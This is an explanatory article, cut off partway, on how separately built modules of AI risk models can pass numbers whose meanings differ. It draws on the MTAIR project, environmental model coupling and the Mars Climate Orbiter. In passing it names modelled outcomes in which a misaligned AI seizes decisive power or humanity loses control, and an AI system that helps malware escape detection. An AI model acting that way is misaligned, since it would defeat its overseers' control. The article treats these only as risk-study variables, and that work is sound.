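# Inconsistent assumptions between the modules of AI risk models

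## What modular AI risk models are and what passes between their parts

An AI risk model is a structured estimate of how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how likely that harm is. Its builders break one large question, such as the chance of a catastrophe before 2070, into smaller questions and combine the answers. The technique is older than AI safety. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on the example of the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which split the failure of a nuclear plant into smaller events, assigned each a probability and combined the probabilities into one estimate.

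Different specialists answer the smaller questions about AI risk. Forecasters who follow chips and algorithms estimate when advanced AI will arrive, economists estimate what it will do to growth, and safety researchers estimate whether people will stay in control of it. A model is modular if these groups can build and run their parts separately and join them afterwards. The joined parts can exchange numbers without any error message even when their builders mean different things by those numbers.

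There is a good reason to accept that danger. Jakub Krys, a researcher at SaferAI, wrote that in the organisation's experience, expert elicitation (the structured collection of expert judgments) works better on a finely divided model than on one broad question about annual risk. Krys treated as a separate question whether the small estimates can be combined reliably into the final figure.

### Modules, interfaces and coupling

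A module is a part of a larger model that specialists can build and run on its own. An interface is where one module's output becomes another module's input, and an interface variable is the quantity or event that passes between them.

A model might have three modules. The timeline module produces a probability for each year in which advanced AI might arrive. The economic module turns an arrival year into a path of growth and investment. The catastrophe module turns the arrival year and the growth path into a probability of disaster. The arrival year is therefore an interface variable that passes to both of the other modules. Usually they receive only the number. What the forecasters counted as "advanced AI", and whether they assumed that no war or ban would intervene, is left in their documentation or never written down.

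Modellers call the connection between two modules coupling. Gettelman and Rood (2016), in *Demystifying Climate Models*, explain the two basic kinds using a global climate model and a more detailed model of, say, rivers or ecosystems. In one-way coupling, the climate model sends information to the detailed model and receives none back. In two-way coupling, the detailed model also sends its results to the climate model. The AI example has one-way coupling if the timeline module only passes the arrival year to the economic module. But faster growth could pay for more chips, which could bring the arrival year forward. Representing that effect requires two-way coupling, with the two modules advancing together through time.

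### Chains of conditional probabilities

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B within the circumstances where A is true. Formally it is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Rearranging that definition gives the rule that most chains of modules rely on:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose the first of the three specialists estimates a 60% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2070. The second estimates a 50% chance that, if it does, systems with harmful goals are deployed. The third estimates a 20% chance that those systems, if deployed, cause a catastrophe. Out of 100 imagined futures, 60 contain advanced AI, 30 of those contain harmful systems, and 6 of those 30 end in catastrophe, so the combined risk is 6%.

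The rule holds whether or not the events influence one another, but each probability must be conditioned on the right events. Suppose the catastrophe specialist overlooks the words "given A and B" and estimates the chance of this catastrophe across all 100 futures, correctly arriving at 6%. The chain then yields 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.06, or 1.8%, because the calculation has discounted twice for the possibility that harmful systems never appear. The total is too low by a factor of more than three, even though every specialist correctly answered the question they considered.

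The best-known chain of this type comes from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. According to the summary *Power Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of several enabling steps to estimate a roughly 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and raised the estimate above 10% a year later.

Many newer models simplify by treating their inputs as independent, so that P(B | A) equals P(B). Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so an attacker who gets past one step is more likely to get past the next. If two steps each succeed half the time, the chance that both succeed is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they always succeed or fail together. Modelling such links takes a lot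 of work, though, because ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be related.

### The MTAIR project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project is an example of modular AI risk modeling. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded its first year. The team started from a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that showed the main disagreements about AI risk and the links between them.

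The team built its larger map in Analytica, a program for drawing and running decision models. Each node is either a single variable or a module containing more nodes. An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first changes the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. Modules on subjects such as hardware progress feed into modules on the paths to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and on takeoff, the speed of change around and after HLMI's arrival. The project treated HLMI as a precursor and likely cause of transformative AI. The map ends in two outcomes: a misaligned AI system or coalition gains decisive power over the rest of the world, or humanity loses control without any single takeover.

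When one module needed a variable from another, the team often added an alias node, a copy that links back to the original and shows its name in italics. An alias shows where two modules connect and guarantees that both use the same value, but the people who wrote the modules may still have understood the variable's name differently.

The whole map is a directed acyclic graph, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Influence between any two variables therefore runs only one way, even where Analytica draws a double-headed arrow between modules because one contains an alias from the other. Manheim's *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes an expert whose forecast of hardware progress depends on economic growth, which early AI might accelerate. Better hardware would then produce better AI, creating a feedback loop. An acyclic model can represent such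 a loop only if its builders use separate copies of the variables for each time period, so that hardware in one year affects growth in the next. Jackson and colleagues note that these time-indexed nodes substantially increase the number of inputs someone must estimate.

Different people wrote the parts of the MTAIR model. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (David Manheim, posting as Davidmanheim, 2021) lists eight posts with their authors. Eth wrote the part on paths to HLMI, Sammy Martin and Eth wrote the part on takeoff, and Cottier wrote the parts on learned optimization (the possibility that training produces a system with goals of its own) and on safety research. Eth also led the integration of the modules.

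The project made limited progress on quantification. In 2021 the team was mainly mapping arguments, and it had tested its elicitation methods internally but not yet on outside experts. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an initial software implementation that can incorporate probability estimates. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), a follow-on within MTAIR, provided a working calculation, using a model with about 150 objects in Analytica. The model's core is Carlsmith's chain of six propositions, which is much simpler than the 2021 map. With estimates from the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, the median probability of existential catastrophe was 9.15%. Some reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the question.

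Models with separable parts developed since MTAIR include the timeline model behind the AI 2027 scenario, the economic model GATE, and the scenario models of Murray and colleagues' *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which link a source of risk to a harm through a sequence of causal steps. It is still unclear whether groups could share and reuse each other's components. Jackson and colleagues think this would require agreement on common abstractions. Cybersecurity has a starting point in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, but they know of no equivalent for loss of control.

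### Interface mismatch

An interface mismatch occurs when an interface variable has different meanings or conditions in the module that supplies it and the module that receives it. The overlooked condition in the 60%, 50%, 20% chain was one example.

Another mismatch could easily arise in MTAIR. One module estimates how long a leading AI project would take to outgrow its rivals and produce more than half of world output. This calculation needs the project's growth rate, but the takeoff module supplies the growth rate of the whole economy after HLMI. The team assumed that the two rates are similar, and called the assumption naive. In an invented example, the project starts with 1% of world output and the interface variable is "output doubles every year". If this describes only the project and its rivals don't grow, the project passes half of world output in under seven years. If it describes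 the whole economy and the project grows at the same rate as its rivals, its share stays at 1%. Readers can challenge the assumption because the MTAIR team stated it, but someone who reused the growth rate without reading the note would introduce a mismatch with no sign that anything was wrong.

Three other problems can look like a mismatch between modules. The first is honest disagreement, where people give different answers to the same question. The second is parameter uncertainty, where the answer to one question has a wide range that more evidence should narrow. More evidence doesn't fix a mismatch, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. The third is an ordinary coding error, such as a missing minus sign, which makes a module depart from what its builders intended. They can find the error by testing that module alone, whereas in a pure mismatch both modules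 pass all their own tests.

Two experts might put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040 at 20% and 60%. If both define AGI as AI that can do any job a person can do, including physical work, then they disagree about the world. At least one estimate is poor, evidence could change their minds, and averaging the two to 40% gives a crude but meaningful forecast of a definite event. A gap this wide is not necessarily a sign of confusion. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes it as common in this field for one expert to say 15% where another says 80%.

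Suppose the expert who said 20% means that demanding definition, while the expert who said 60% means AI that matches people at most desk work. Any system that meets the demanding definition also meets the easier one, so the easier milestone must be at least as probable. One person could consistently hold both numbers by assigning a 20% chance to reaching both milestones by 2040, 40% to reaching only the desk-work milestone, and 40% to reaching neither. Averaging the two experts' numbers gives 40%, which is no longer a forecast of either milestone.

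Mismatched definitions distort the result when one module passes its forecast to another, and nothing in the calculation flags the mismatch. Suppose a catastrophe module assigns a 10% chance of disaster given AGI in the demanding sense. Combined with the matching forecast of 20%, this gives a 2% chance of disaster. The desk-work forecast of 60% would give 6%, and the average of the two forecasts, 40%, would give 4%.

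A modeller can tell the two situations apart by asking both experts for estimates under both definitions. If the expert who said 60% gives 25% for the demanding milestone, then 35 of the 40 points between them came from the definition and 5 are disagreement. If that expert gives 5% instead, the one with the higher headline number is the more sceptical of the two. Matching numbers don't establish agreement either, since two experts can both say 40% about different events. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* notes that asking for an HLMI timeline is unhelpful if respondents have different ideas of what the term means, so the MTAIR team started by having people sort cards of AI terms into groups and explain their choices, and left numerical estimates for later.

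### A silent failure: the Mars Climate Orbiter

The standard illustration of a mismatch is NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. The spacecraft kept its orientation with spinning wheels and periodically fired its thrusters to remove the momentum that built up in the wheels. Each firing also changed the spacecraft's path slightly. Ground software wrote the size of each push to a file, which the navigators' software used to work out where the orbiter was. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, the metric unit of impulse, but the file contained pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45.

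The interface had already failed once in an obvious way. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files at all because of format errors and incorrect attitude data, which engineers worked to fix. From April 1999 the files had the correct format, so the navigators could use them, but the data was in the wrong units. Within about a week the navigators could tell that something was underestimating the thruster firings. The cause was hard to find because they tracked the craft by Doppler shift, which reveals motion along the line from Earth, and most of the thrust pointed across that line. The orbiter's own software had used the right units and was sending its velocity figures to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch.

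The orbiter reached Mars on September 23, 1999. Its planned closest approach was 226 km, but NASA later put the actual distance at 57 km, well below the 80 km it could have survived. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009) reports that the agency's investigators found no evidence of complete end-to-end testing of the thruster software.

The orbiter's mismatch was also a coding error, because the ground software broke a written specification. Checking the software against that specification would have exposed the error, but modellers of AI risk often have no such document. Their mismatches are harder to repair, too. Multiplying by 4.45 converts pound-seconds to newton-seconds, but no fixed factor converts a forecast of AI that can do desk work into a forecast of AI that can do every job. The orbiter's navigators had tracking data that conflicted with their model, but the catastrophes in AI risk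 models have not happened, as Jackson and colleagues point out, so there are no outcomes to compare with the final number.

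## Semantic interoperability in environmental modelling

Environmental modellers have been joining models from different disciplines since the 1970s, because few of their questions fall within one discipline. For example, whether farmers upstream of a bay should use less fertiliser depends on crops, rivers, algae and farm incomes. Joining models also lets each group use other groups' best knowledge. *Integrated environmental modeling* (Laniak, Olchin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a groundwater model, which has to include rivers in some form. Its builders don't specialise in rivers, so their river code tends to go out of date, and they would do better to connect their model to one that river specialists maintain.

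Even getting the programs to run together is hard. *Exploring low-carbon transitions by means of model integration*, a 2014 slide presentation by Voinov, Belete and Filatova, lists the software problems: models use different programming languages, divide space into different grids and track time independently. Standards have solved part of this. OpenMI, for instance, defines how linked models exchange data while they run. If every model can start, advance by one step, supply data and stop on command, one program can control them all.

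Such standards don't solve the modelling problems, which Voinov and colleagues list separately. Different teams built the parts at different times and for different purposes, and may have made incompatible assumptions. The presentation came from COMPLEX, a European climate project. The first models the project considered linking included two equilibrium models of economies and an agent-based model, which simulates the separate decisions of many firms and households. In an equilibrium model, the electricity price is by definition the price at which supply matches demand, whereas in an agent-based model it results from the agents' decisions, and supply may fall short for months. A program can easily pass the price from the agent-based model to the equilibrium model, but the equilibrium model would then treat a price caused by a temporary shortage as one that keeps supply and demand in lasting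 balance.

Balbi, Bagstad and colleagues (2022) distinguish syntactic from semantic interoperability in *The global environmental agenda urgently needs a semantic web of knowledge*. Syntactic interoperability requires compatible data formats and communication protocols. Semantic interoperability also requires the receiving system to identify correctly what the data mean and use them appropriately.

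### The levels of interoperability

Laniak and colleagues use a finer scale, adapted from Wang and co-authors (2009). The table uses invented examples to follow one interface variable up this scale. The variable is the nitrogen load, which is the amount of nitrogen a river carries into a bay. A watershed module simulates the land that drains into the river and supplies the load to an estuary module, which simulates the bay and uses the load to predict the growth of algae.

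| Level | What the two sides share | Nitrogen load |
|---|---|---|
| L0: none | Nothing | The modules run separately. |
| L1: technical | Bits and bytes | The watershed module's file arrives intact. |
| L2: syntactic | Format | The estuary module finds the date and the load in the right columns. |
| L3: semantic | Meaning of the data | Both teams mean kilograms of total nitrogen per day, and not nitrate alone. |
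| L4: pragmatic | Use of the data | The watershed team knows that the load will feed algae, which absorb some forms of nitrogen much faster than others. |
| L5: dynamic | Effect of the data | Both teams know how the bay responds as the load changes, for example that a storm's nitrogen arriving in two days has a different effect from the same amount spread over a month. |
| L6: conceptual | Assumptions and constraints | Both teams have documented their assumptions about rainfall, farmland and population, and the assumptions are compatible. |

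Agreement at one level can hide a failure at the next. Suppose the river carries 100 kg of nitrogen a day, and algae can quickly use 60 kg of it. Both teams agree that "load" means total nitrogen, so the exchange succeeds at L3. But if the estuary module treats all 100 kg as food for algae, it overstates their food supply by two-thirds.

A missing file or an unreadable format usually stops the program, so failures at L1 and L2 tend to be noticed. At higher levels, the load is still a valid number even when something has gone wrong. The Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster files failed first at L2 and then, after engineers repaired the format, at L3. Laniak and colleagues point out that the levels differ in what information people exchange, not in the technology that carries it. Better software therefore won't move two models from L2 to L6 unless someone also writes down what the models assume.

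### Semantics and ontology

Laniak and colleagues distinguish two things that must match when modellers join components. They use "semantics" for the specification of the information that passes between the components, and "ontology" for the conceptual compatibility of the components themselves. Modellers can check that compatibility if each component has an ontology in a more concrete sense, an explicit list of the things the component contains and the relations between them.

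The nitrogen load shows why a clear definition isn't enough. Both teams might agree that it means kilograms of total nitrogen per day entering the bay. In the watershed module, all the nitrogen enters at the river mouth, so its builders have added the nitrogen that seeps through the ground to the river's total. The estuary module has a separate entry for seepage along the shore, with its own estimate, so the joined model counts the seepage twice. The teams could find this error by comparing lists of the routes by which nitrogen reaches the bay, but not by comparing the units and definition of "load".

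Laniak and colleagues reviewed the field and found no general guidelines, best practices or standards for defining or harmonising either semantics or ontology. Teams that joined models settled these questions themselves, explicitly or implicitly. One group building an emergency response system, for example, picked a fixed set of models that were already conceptually consistent and mapped variables between them. This works for the chosen set, but anyone adding another model has to repeat the process.

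The lack of a standard also weakened peer review. A hydrologist can review the river module and an economist the farming module, but neither is an expert on the connection between the two modules. Participants in the workshops behind the paper doubted that reviews by separate specialists were enough, especially since modellers often did not document their decisions about the connection.

### What a software interface leaves out

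A programmer who connects two models sees a list of inputs and outputs, which might include a decimal number called "temperature". The program accepts any decimal number for it, whether that is air or soil temperature, a daily average or a daily maximum. The original modeller knew which one the equations needed and why, but the code doesn't record this.

In *Enriching environmental software model interfaces through ontology-based tools*, Athanasiadis, Rizzoli and colleagues (2011) call software interfaces "poor reflections" of how modellers see their models, because the interfaces don't represent the complexity of the assumptions. They consider this one reason groups seldom reuse each other's environmental models.

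Several members of the group had made the case in more detail in 2005. In *Semantic links in integrated modelling frameworks*, Rizzoli, Donatelli and colleagues argued that even an interface that is clear and reusable as software may not be enough for someone else to reuse the model soundly. This does little harm in a small group, but in a large community, joining components is a struggle that can easily produce incoherent results.

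Their first proposal was the domain class, a data structure that stores a variable's unit, permitted range and default value alongside its value. The program can then check each number before using it. If the permitted range for air temperature is −60 to 60 °C, the check will reject a reading of 95 that someone recorded in Fahrenheit. But it will miss most mismatches, because they involve values within the permitted range, such as a daily maximum of 30 °C entered into a model that needs the daily average of 22 °C.

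A domain class also depends on the software framework it was written for. Rizzoli and colleagues therefore proposed describing a model's interface outside the code, in a shared, public ontology. Software could then generate code for different frameworks from the same description. A reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions from formal statements, could also search the descriptions for conflicts.

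### Dictionaries, ontologies and annotation

The simplest remedy is a list of standard names. If one file has a column named "precip" and another has one named "rain", a program can't tell whether they hold the same quantity. Climate researchers have the Climate and Forecast (CF) convention for this purpose, and hydrologists have a controlled vocabulary, a fixed set of permitted terms, from the university consortium CUAHSI. Such lists help people match variables from different sources, but they cover little of what the models assume about those variables.

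FRAMES, an American system for linking environmental models, goes further by using data dictionaries. Each dictionary defines a standard set of information that a type of model produces or consumes, including how the variables are related. Any watershed model that supplies everything in the relevant dictionary can replace another. Laniak and colleagues judge that the dictionaries improve ontological consistency but do not guarantee it. The seepage could still be double-counted, because both teams could fill in the dictionary's entry for "nitrogen load" correctly.

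SEAMLESS, a European project on farming and the environment, formalised both the information exchanged and the concepts behind it. Its ontology, SeamAg, starts from basic concepts such as units, space and time. It then describes the farming world as actors who take actions under certain conditions in an environment, and it describes models and software applications separately. According to Laniak and colleagues, any component that conforms to the SEAMLESS definitions can join a workflow with assurance of both semantic and ontological consistency. That assurance is limited to what the definitions cover, and it is easier to provide within one project than across a whole field. Voinov and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether an ontology for multidisciplinary models would have to cover every concept in all the disciplines involved.

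With semantic annotation, independent groups keep the data and models they have already built and label them with terms from shared ontologies, which both people and machines can read. Ferdinando Villa and colleagues set out a version of this approach in *Semantics for interoperability of distributed data and models* (2017), after almost a decade of work with researchers who model societies and ecosystems together. They define interoperability in terms of scale as well as meaning, since two models can describe the same thing at scales too different to connect. Their language and software became part of ARIES, a system that assembles environmental models from parts labelled this way.

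*Interoperability for ecosystem service assessments* (Bagstad, Balbi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a mismatch from an earlier international comparison of models. Two of the models produced a figure for "pollination services", but they defined it differently. GLOBIO-ES calculated the fraction of cropland that pollinators could potentially serve, while InVEST calculated the proportion of agricultural land whose pollination needs are met. If 80 of 100 hectares of crops lay within reach of wild bees and 50 received enough pollination, GLOBIO-ES would give 80% and InVEST 50%, each correct under its own definition.

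Bagstad and colleagues rewrote the two definitions with labels from the ARIES ontologies. The GLOBIO-ES measure became a proportion of potentially pollinated cropland, and the InVEST measure became a proportion of actually pollinated agricultural vegetation, a category that includes cropland. The labels show two differences that the shared name had hidden. GLOBIO-ES measures potential rather than actual pollination, and it covers a narrower category of land. Software could now warn a user not to compare the figures directly, and it can also score how far apart two definitions are. But converting the 80% to the 50% requires knowing how many bees actually visit the fields, which the labels don't provide.

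Some of what a modeller needs to know is also hard to put into labels. *Harmonizing semantic annotations for computational models in biology* acknowledges that annotations cannot yet capture a model's intended purpose, which is central to L4. Bagstad and colleagues want machine-readable rules that state where a model is fit for reuse, such as in cities of a certain size or in a certain climate zone. They note that people usually have to look for this information in literature reviews and the discussion sections of papers, and that more research is needed on how to express it formally.

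### How widely modellers use these remedies

Most environmental modellers still don't use tools for semantic interoperability, although these have existed for two decades. Bagstad and colleagues report that several ontologies relevant to ecosystem services have been little used to make data and models interoperable. They also cite a 2022 assessment of INCA, a European tool for ecosystem accounts, against the FAIR principles, under which scientific data and software should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. INCA fully met eight of 15 criteria for software and six of 15 for data, and did worst on interoperability. Its developers have since made substantial progress in connecting it to ARIES.

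The approach has at least one official application. ARIES for SEEA, released in April 2021, helps national statistical offices compile environmental accounts under a United Nations standard. Balbi and colleagues present it as a demonstration that the approach works, but several of them also work on ARIES, so their assessment is not independent.

The most detailed evidence on adoption comes from farming. Baker, Drury and Botvina (2026), in *Agrisemantics*, interviewed 28 specialists and surveyed 76 practitioners about shared agricultural vocabularies such as AGROVOC, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization maintains. Adoption remained limited despite substantial investment. Interviewees complained most about inadequate tools. They also described high initial costs, managers who saw no benefit, and projects that ended when their funding did. The researchers had recruited people with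 a record of work on these vocabularies, which makes the negative answers stronger evidence. The study also describes how makers of farm machinery successfully cooperated on a data standard called ADAPT because they all had a business need for it.

Existing vocabularies need maintenance, too. Pulieri, Basset, Mazzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing semantic interoperability in environmental sciences*, examined 540 vocabularies, ontologies and similar resources and found that 22.4% had no version information or appeared in different versions in different catalogues. Two groups could therefore use the same term from the same vocabulary in their models but mean different things by it, if the definition had changed between versions.

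More recent work has attracted interest but has not been generally adopted. A 2025 overview from EOSC, the European Open Science Cloud, found that project teams were engaged and mostly pleased with the results, but that their efforts were fragmented and had led to limited implementations. The main benefit was that data became easier to find, which is still some way from joining models correctly. *Integrating Semantic Models & Automated Metadata Enrichment to Advance Environmental Data Interoperability* (Rawsthorne, Trembath and colleagues, 2026) describes work under way in Britain to develop a vocabulary for observed properties and to trial I-ADOPT, a framework for describing such properties in a standard way.

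Shared terms have been much more successful in genetics than in environmental modelling. Bagstad and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes the success in genomics partly to community involvement, clear goals, limited scope and early use. They add that agreement is usually easier in small, single-discipline communities, and that an interdisciplinary field may have to settle for definitions that are practical, consistent and recognisable to everyone.

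### Integronsters and the Chesapeake Bay

In their 2013 paper *"Integronsters", integral and integrated modeling*, Alexey Voinov and the ecologist Herman Shugart raise an objection that would stand even if every team used the same definitions. An integronster is a joined model that works as software but is misshapen as a model. Voinov's slides illustrate the idea with René Magritte's *Collective Invention*, a painting of a creature with the head of a fish and the legs of a human, each well formed on its own.

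Voinov and Shugart use the models for the Chesapeake Bay, on the east coast of the United States, as their example. *Chesapeake Bay environmental models*, from the University of Maryland research centre UMCES, describes a linked system with modules for the air, the watershed, the movement of water in the bay, water quality and living resources. Officials want to know how the bay would respond to different plans for reducing nutrients and sediment.

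Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches measurements. Environmental modellers can rarely avoid it, because they can't derive figures such as the growth rate of algae in a particular bay from theory alone. The Chesapeake modellers calibrated their models with long-term monitoring data.

Suppose the teams building a watershed module (A) and an estuary module (B) calibrate them separately. B's builders feed it measurements of the nitrogen that entered the bay and adjust it until it reproduces the measured algae. A's builders adjust their module to match the measured nitrogen, but no model matches its data perfectly. Once someone joins the modules, B receives A's estimate instead of the measurements, so it fits the observed algae less well even though nobody has changed it.

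In a hypothetical case, the measured nitrogen load is 100 units and the measured amount of algae is 50, so B's builders set it to predict 0.5 units of algae per unit of nitrogen. A always overestimates the load by 20 units, so it gives 120. With A's output as its input, B predicts 60 units of algae, 10 too many.

The obvious response, recalibrating B, adds a second error that compensates for the error in A. If B's builders lower the rate from 0.5, which was correct, to about 0.417, B turns 120 units of nitrogen into 50 units of algae and the joined model matches the measurements again. The good fit then hides both errors.

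Models also keep changing. When a panel reviewed the watershed model for the Chesapeake Bay Program (2008), the latest version was still being calibrated and its documentation was incomplete. In the invented example, suppose A's builders fix their mistake, so that A gives the correct load of 100. The recalibrated B turns this into about 42 units of algae, so fixing A has made the joined model worse. B's builders have to recalibrate again, as do the builders of any module that receives B's output, which defeats the purpose of modularity.

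Feedback between modules adds to the difficulty, and Voinov and colleagues warn that two-way coupling can cause problems for calibration. If B also sends results back to A, adjusting either module changes the other's input, and it becomes hard to tell which one caused a poor fit.

### Passing changes from an observed baseline

Voinov and Shugart propose to put the measurements between the modules. B continues to receive the measured load as its baseline, and A supplies only the change that it predicts from that baseline. To find out what a fertiliser limit would do, the modellers run A twice, once for present conditions and once with the limit, and add the difference to the measured load:

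input to B = measured load + (A's load with the limit − A's load at present)

With no limit, the difference is zero and B receives exactly the measurements its builders used to calibrate it. They have no reason to adjust B, and A's builders can correct their module without affecting B's fit.

Suppose the limit would really reduce the load from 100 to 70, and therefore the algae from 50 to 35. A, still 20 units too high, predicts a fall from 120 to 90. The three ways of connecting the modules give these results:

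| Connection | Algae at present (true value 50) | Algae with the limit (true value 35) |
|---|---|---|
| A's output goes straight into the original B | 60 | 45 |
| A's output goes into the recalibrated B | 50 | 37.5 |
| A's change goes on top of the measured load | 50 | 35 |

The recalibrated model shows no error in the only column anyone can check at the time. Its error appears when officials use it to predict the effect of the limit, the purpose they built it for.

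This method gives the wrong answer if A is always 20% too high instead of 20 units too high. A would then predict a fall from 120 to 84, and adding that change to the measured load of 100 would give 64, when the true figure is 70. The modellers should instead multiply the measured load by 84/120, which gives 70. They therefore need some idea of whether A's error is constant or proportional. The comparison of pollination models took a similar approach, harmonising the figures by hand and comparing proportional changes because the levels were not comparable.

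Passing changes also does not correct errors in the changes themselves. If nitrogen already in the ground keeps seeping into the river for years, the limit might reduce the load by only 15 units. A module that overlooks the seepage would still predict a reduction of 30, and the baseline method would pass that figure to B.

### Building a model whole or joining existing ones

Voinov concludes more broadly that building a model as a whole may be better than assembling existing ones. Voinov distinguishes integrated models, which connect components that separate teams have already built, from integral models, which combine knowledge instead of software. One team builds an integral model within a single modelling approach and cares more about how the whole system behaves than about the details of each part.

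An integral model avoids many interface mismatches because the same people decide what "nitrogen load" means wherever it occurs, and can calibrate the whole model at once. However, they may lack expertise in some of the fields the model covers. Voinov and colleagues acknowledge that integral models have a disciplinary bias. A team of hydrologists, for example, will probably represent farmers crudely. Voinov's team also worked on joining existing models in COMPLEX, so the advice does not reject assembly in all cases.

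Laniak and colleagues are more optimistic about assembling models from separate components. They want researchers to publish components with explicit semantics and ontologies so that others can find and combine them. That could remove the ambiguity at an interface, but even when two modules are perfectly documented, errors in one can still offset errors in the other after calibration. However, no single team is likely to match the combined knowledge of specialists in air, rivers and fisheries. A reasonable compromise for environmental models is to join specialists' modules where measurements exist at the interface and to be much more wary where they don't.

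AI risk modellers face the same choice with less data. Carlsmith's chain of six propositions is close to an integral model, because one person defined all the steps. MTAIR is in between, since different people wrote the modules but one team integrated them. In Krys's experience, experts give better answers to finely divided questions, which favours more modules. But each additional module adds interfaces at which meanings can diverge.

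### What carries over to AI risk models

The baseline method works for AI wherever someone has measured the interface variable. Records exist of past spending on chips, computing power used in training and revenue of AI companies. If a timeline module underestimates last year's investment, an economic module can start from the recorded figure and take only the predicted change from the timeline module.

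No such record exists for the arrival of transformative AI or its aftermath. Modellers could use an agreed forecast as the baseline instead, much as climate researchers share scenarios. Suppose the agreed arrival year is 2045, and a timeline module gives 2038 under present policies and 2043 under strict limits on chips. The five-year delay is added to the agreed year, so the economic module receives 2050. The timeline team can then revise its general outlook without the economists having to adjust their module.

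But the substitution also removed a gap of seven years between the module and the agreed forecast. In the Chesapeake example, a similar gap was A's error, because people had measured the river. Here the error could just as well lie in the agreed forecast, because nobody can measure an arrival year in advance. The agreed forecast makes the modules consistent with one another but provides no evidence that any of them is right. It also doesn't resolve differences in meaning. Limits on chips might delay AI that can do desk work by five years and AI that can do every job by ten, so the economists still need to know which milestone the delay refers to.

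Compensating errors can arise without calibration data, because people can adjust a module until the final figure looks plausible. In the earlier AGI example, feeding the desk-work forecast into the catastrophe module raised the risk from 2% to 6%. A modeller who finds 6% too high might reduce the module's 10% chance of disaster to 3.3%, which restores the correct total of 2% only because the two errors cancel. When someone later replaces the desk-work forecast of 60% with the proper 20%, the total falls to 0.7%. On the Chesapeake, a modeller could discover such an adjustment by testing B alone against the measured load. A catastrophe module has no measured outcomes to test against, so others will discover the adjustment only if the modeller recorded it.

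Written definitions are easier to transfer to AI risk models because they require no observations. A model with three modules may have only a few interface variables, which its builders could describe in a short data dictionary without a formal ontology or special software. The entry for "arrival year" would name the milestone, say whether the date refers to the first working system or to widespread use, and list what the forecasters assumed about wars and bans. Experience in farming and ecology suggests that people will keep such a dictionary up to date only if it is small and they need it for their own work. AI risk modelling is a small field, which should make agreement easier, but its economists, forecasters and safety researchers use different vocabularies, including what they call "advanced AI".

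## One label, several definitions of advanced AI

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive usually refer to transformative AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Each label has several published definitions. Some describe what AI can do and others describe its effect on the economy, and the events they define could happen decades apart.

### Transformative AI

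Writing for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI twice. The rough definition is the familiar one, a transition at least on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed definition lists three developments, any one of which is enough:

- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition
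- AI that could do the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, at roughly human cost
- surveillance, weapons or another AI technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition

Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but that neither strictly implies the other. For example, AI might be able to do most jobs while laws and habits keep it from doing them.

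Ajeya Cotra's 2020 timeline forecast, also for Open Philanthropy, quantified the historical comparison. World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The current rate is 2–3%, so Cotra counted software as transformative if it would raise growth tenfold again, to 20–30%, once people used it wherever that was profitable. At 20% a year, the world economy doubles in less than four years.

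Economists have set a much lower bar. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, require growth in total factor productivity of at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If it has historically grown by 1% a year, growth of 3% a year would be enough.

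Another approach is to define advanced AI by how much human work it does. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defines AI as transformative if it replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. However, the paper's survey asked when it would be feasible for AI to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. Employers may not use a system even when it is feasible, so the survey's dates could be earlier than the date when AI becomes transformative by the paper's definition.

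The definition can also change while the label stays the same. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a Cold Takes summary of Cotra's forecast for general readers, focused on AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. That is a capability, whereas Cotra had defined transformative AI by its effect on growth. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) then moved the forecast earlier, to a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050, and a lower bar for transformative AI was one of the main reasons. Using the new forecast in an economic module built for 20% growth would treat the whole revision as faster progress, including the part that came from the lower bar.

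### Artificial general intelligence

AI could transform society without being general. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that labels such as AGI and HLMI focus most concern on systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. People who use these labels differ on how general and how capable a system must be to qualify.

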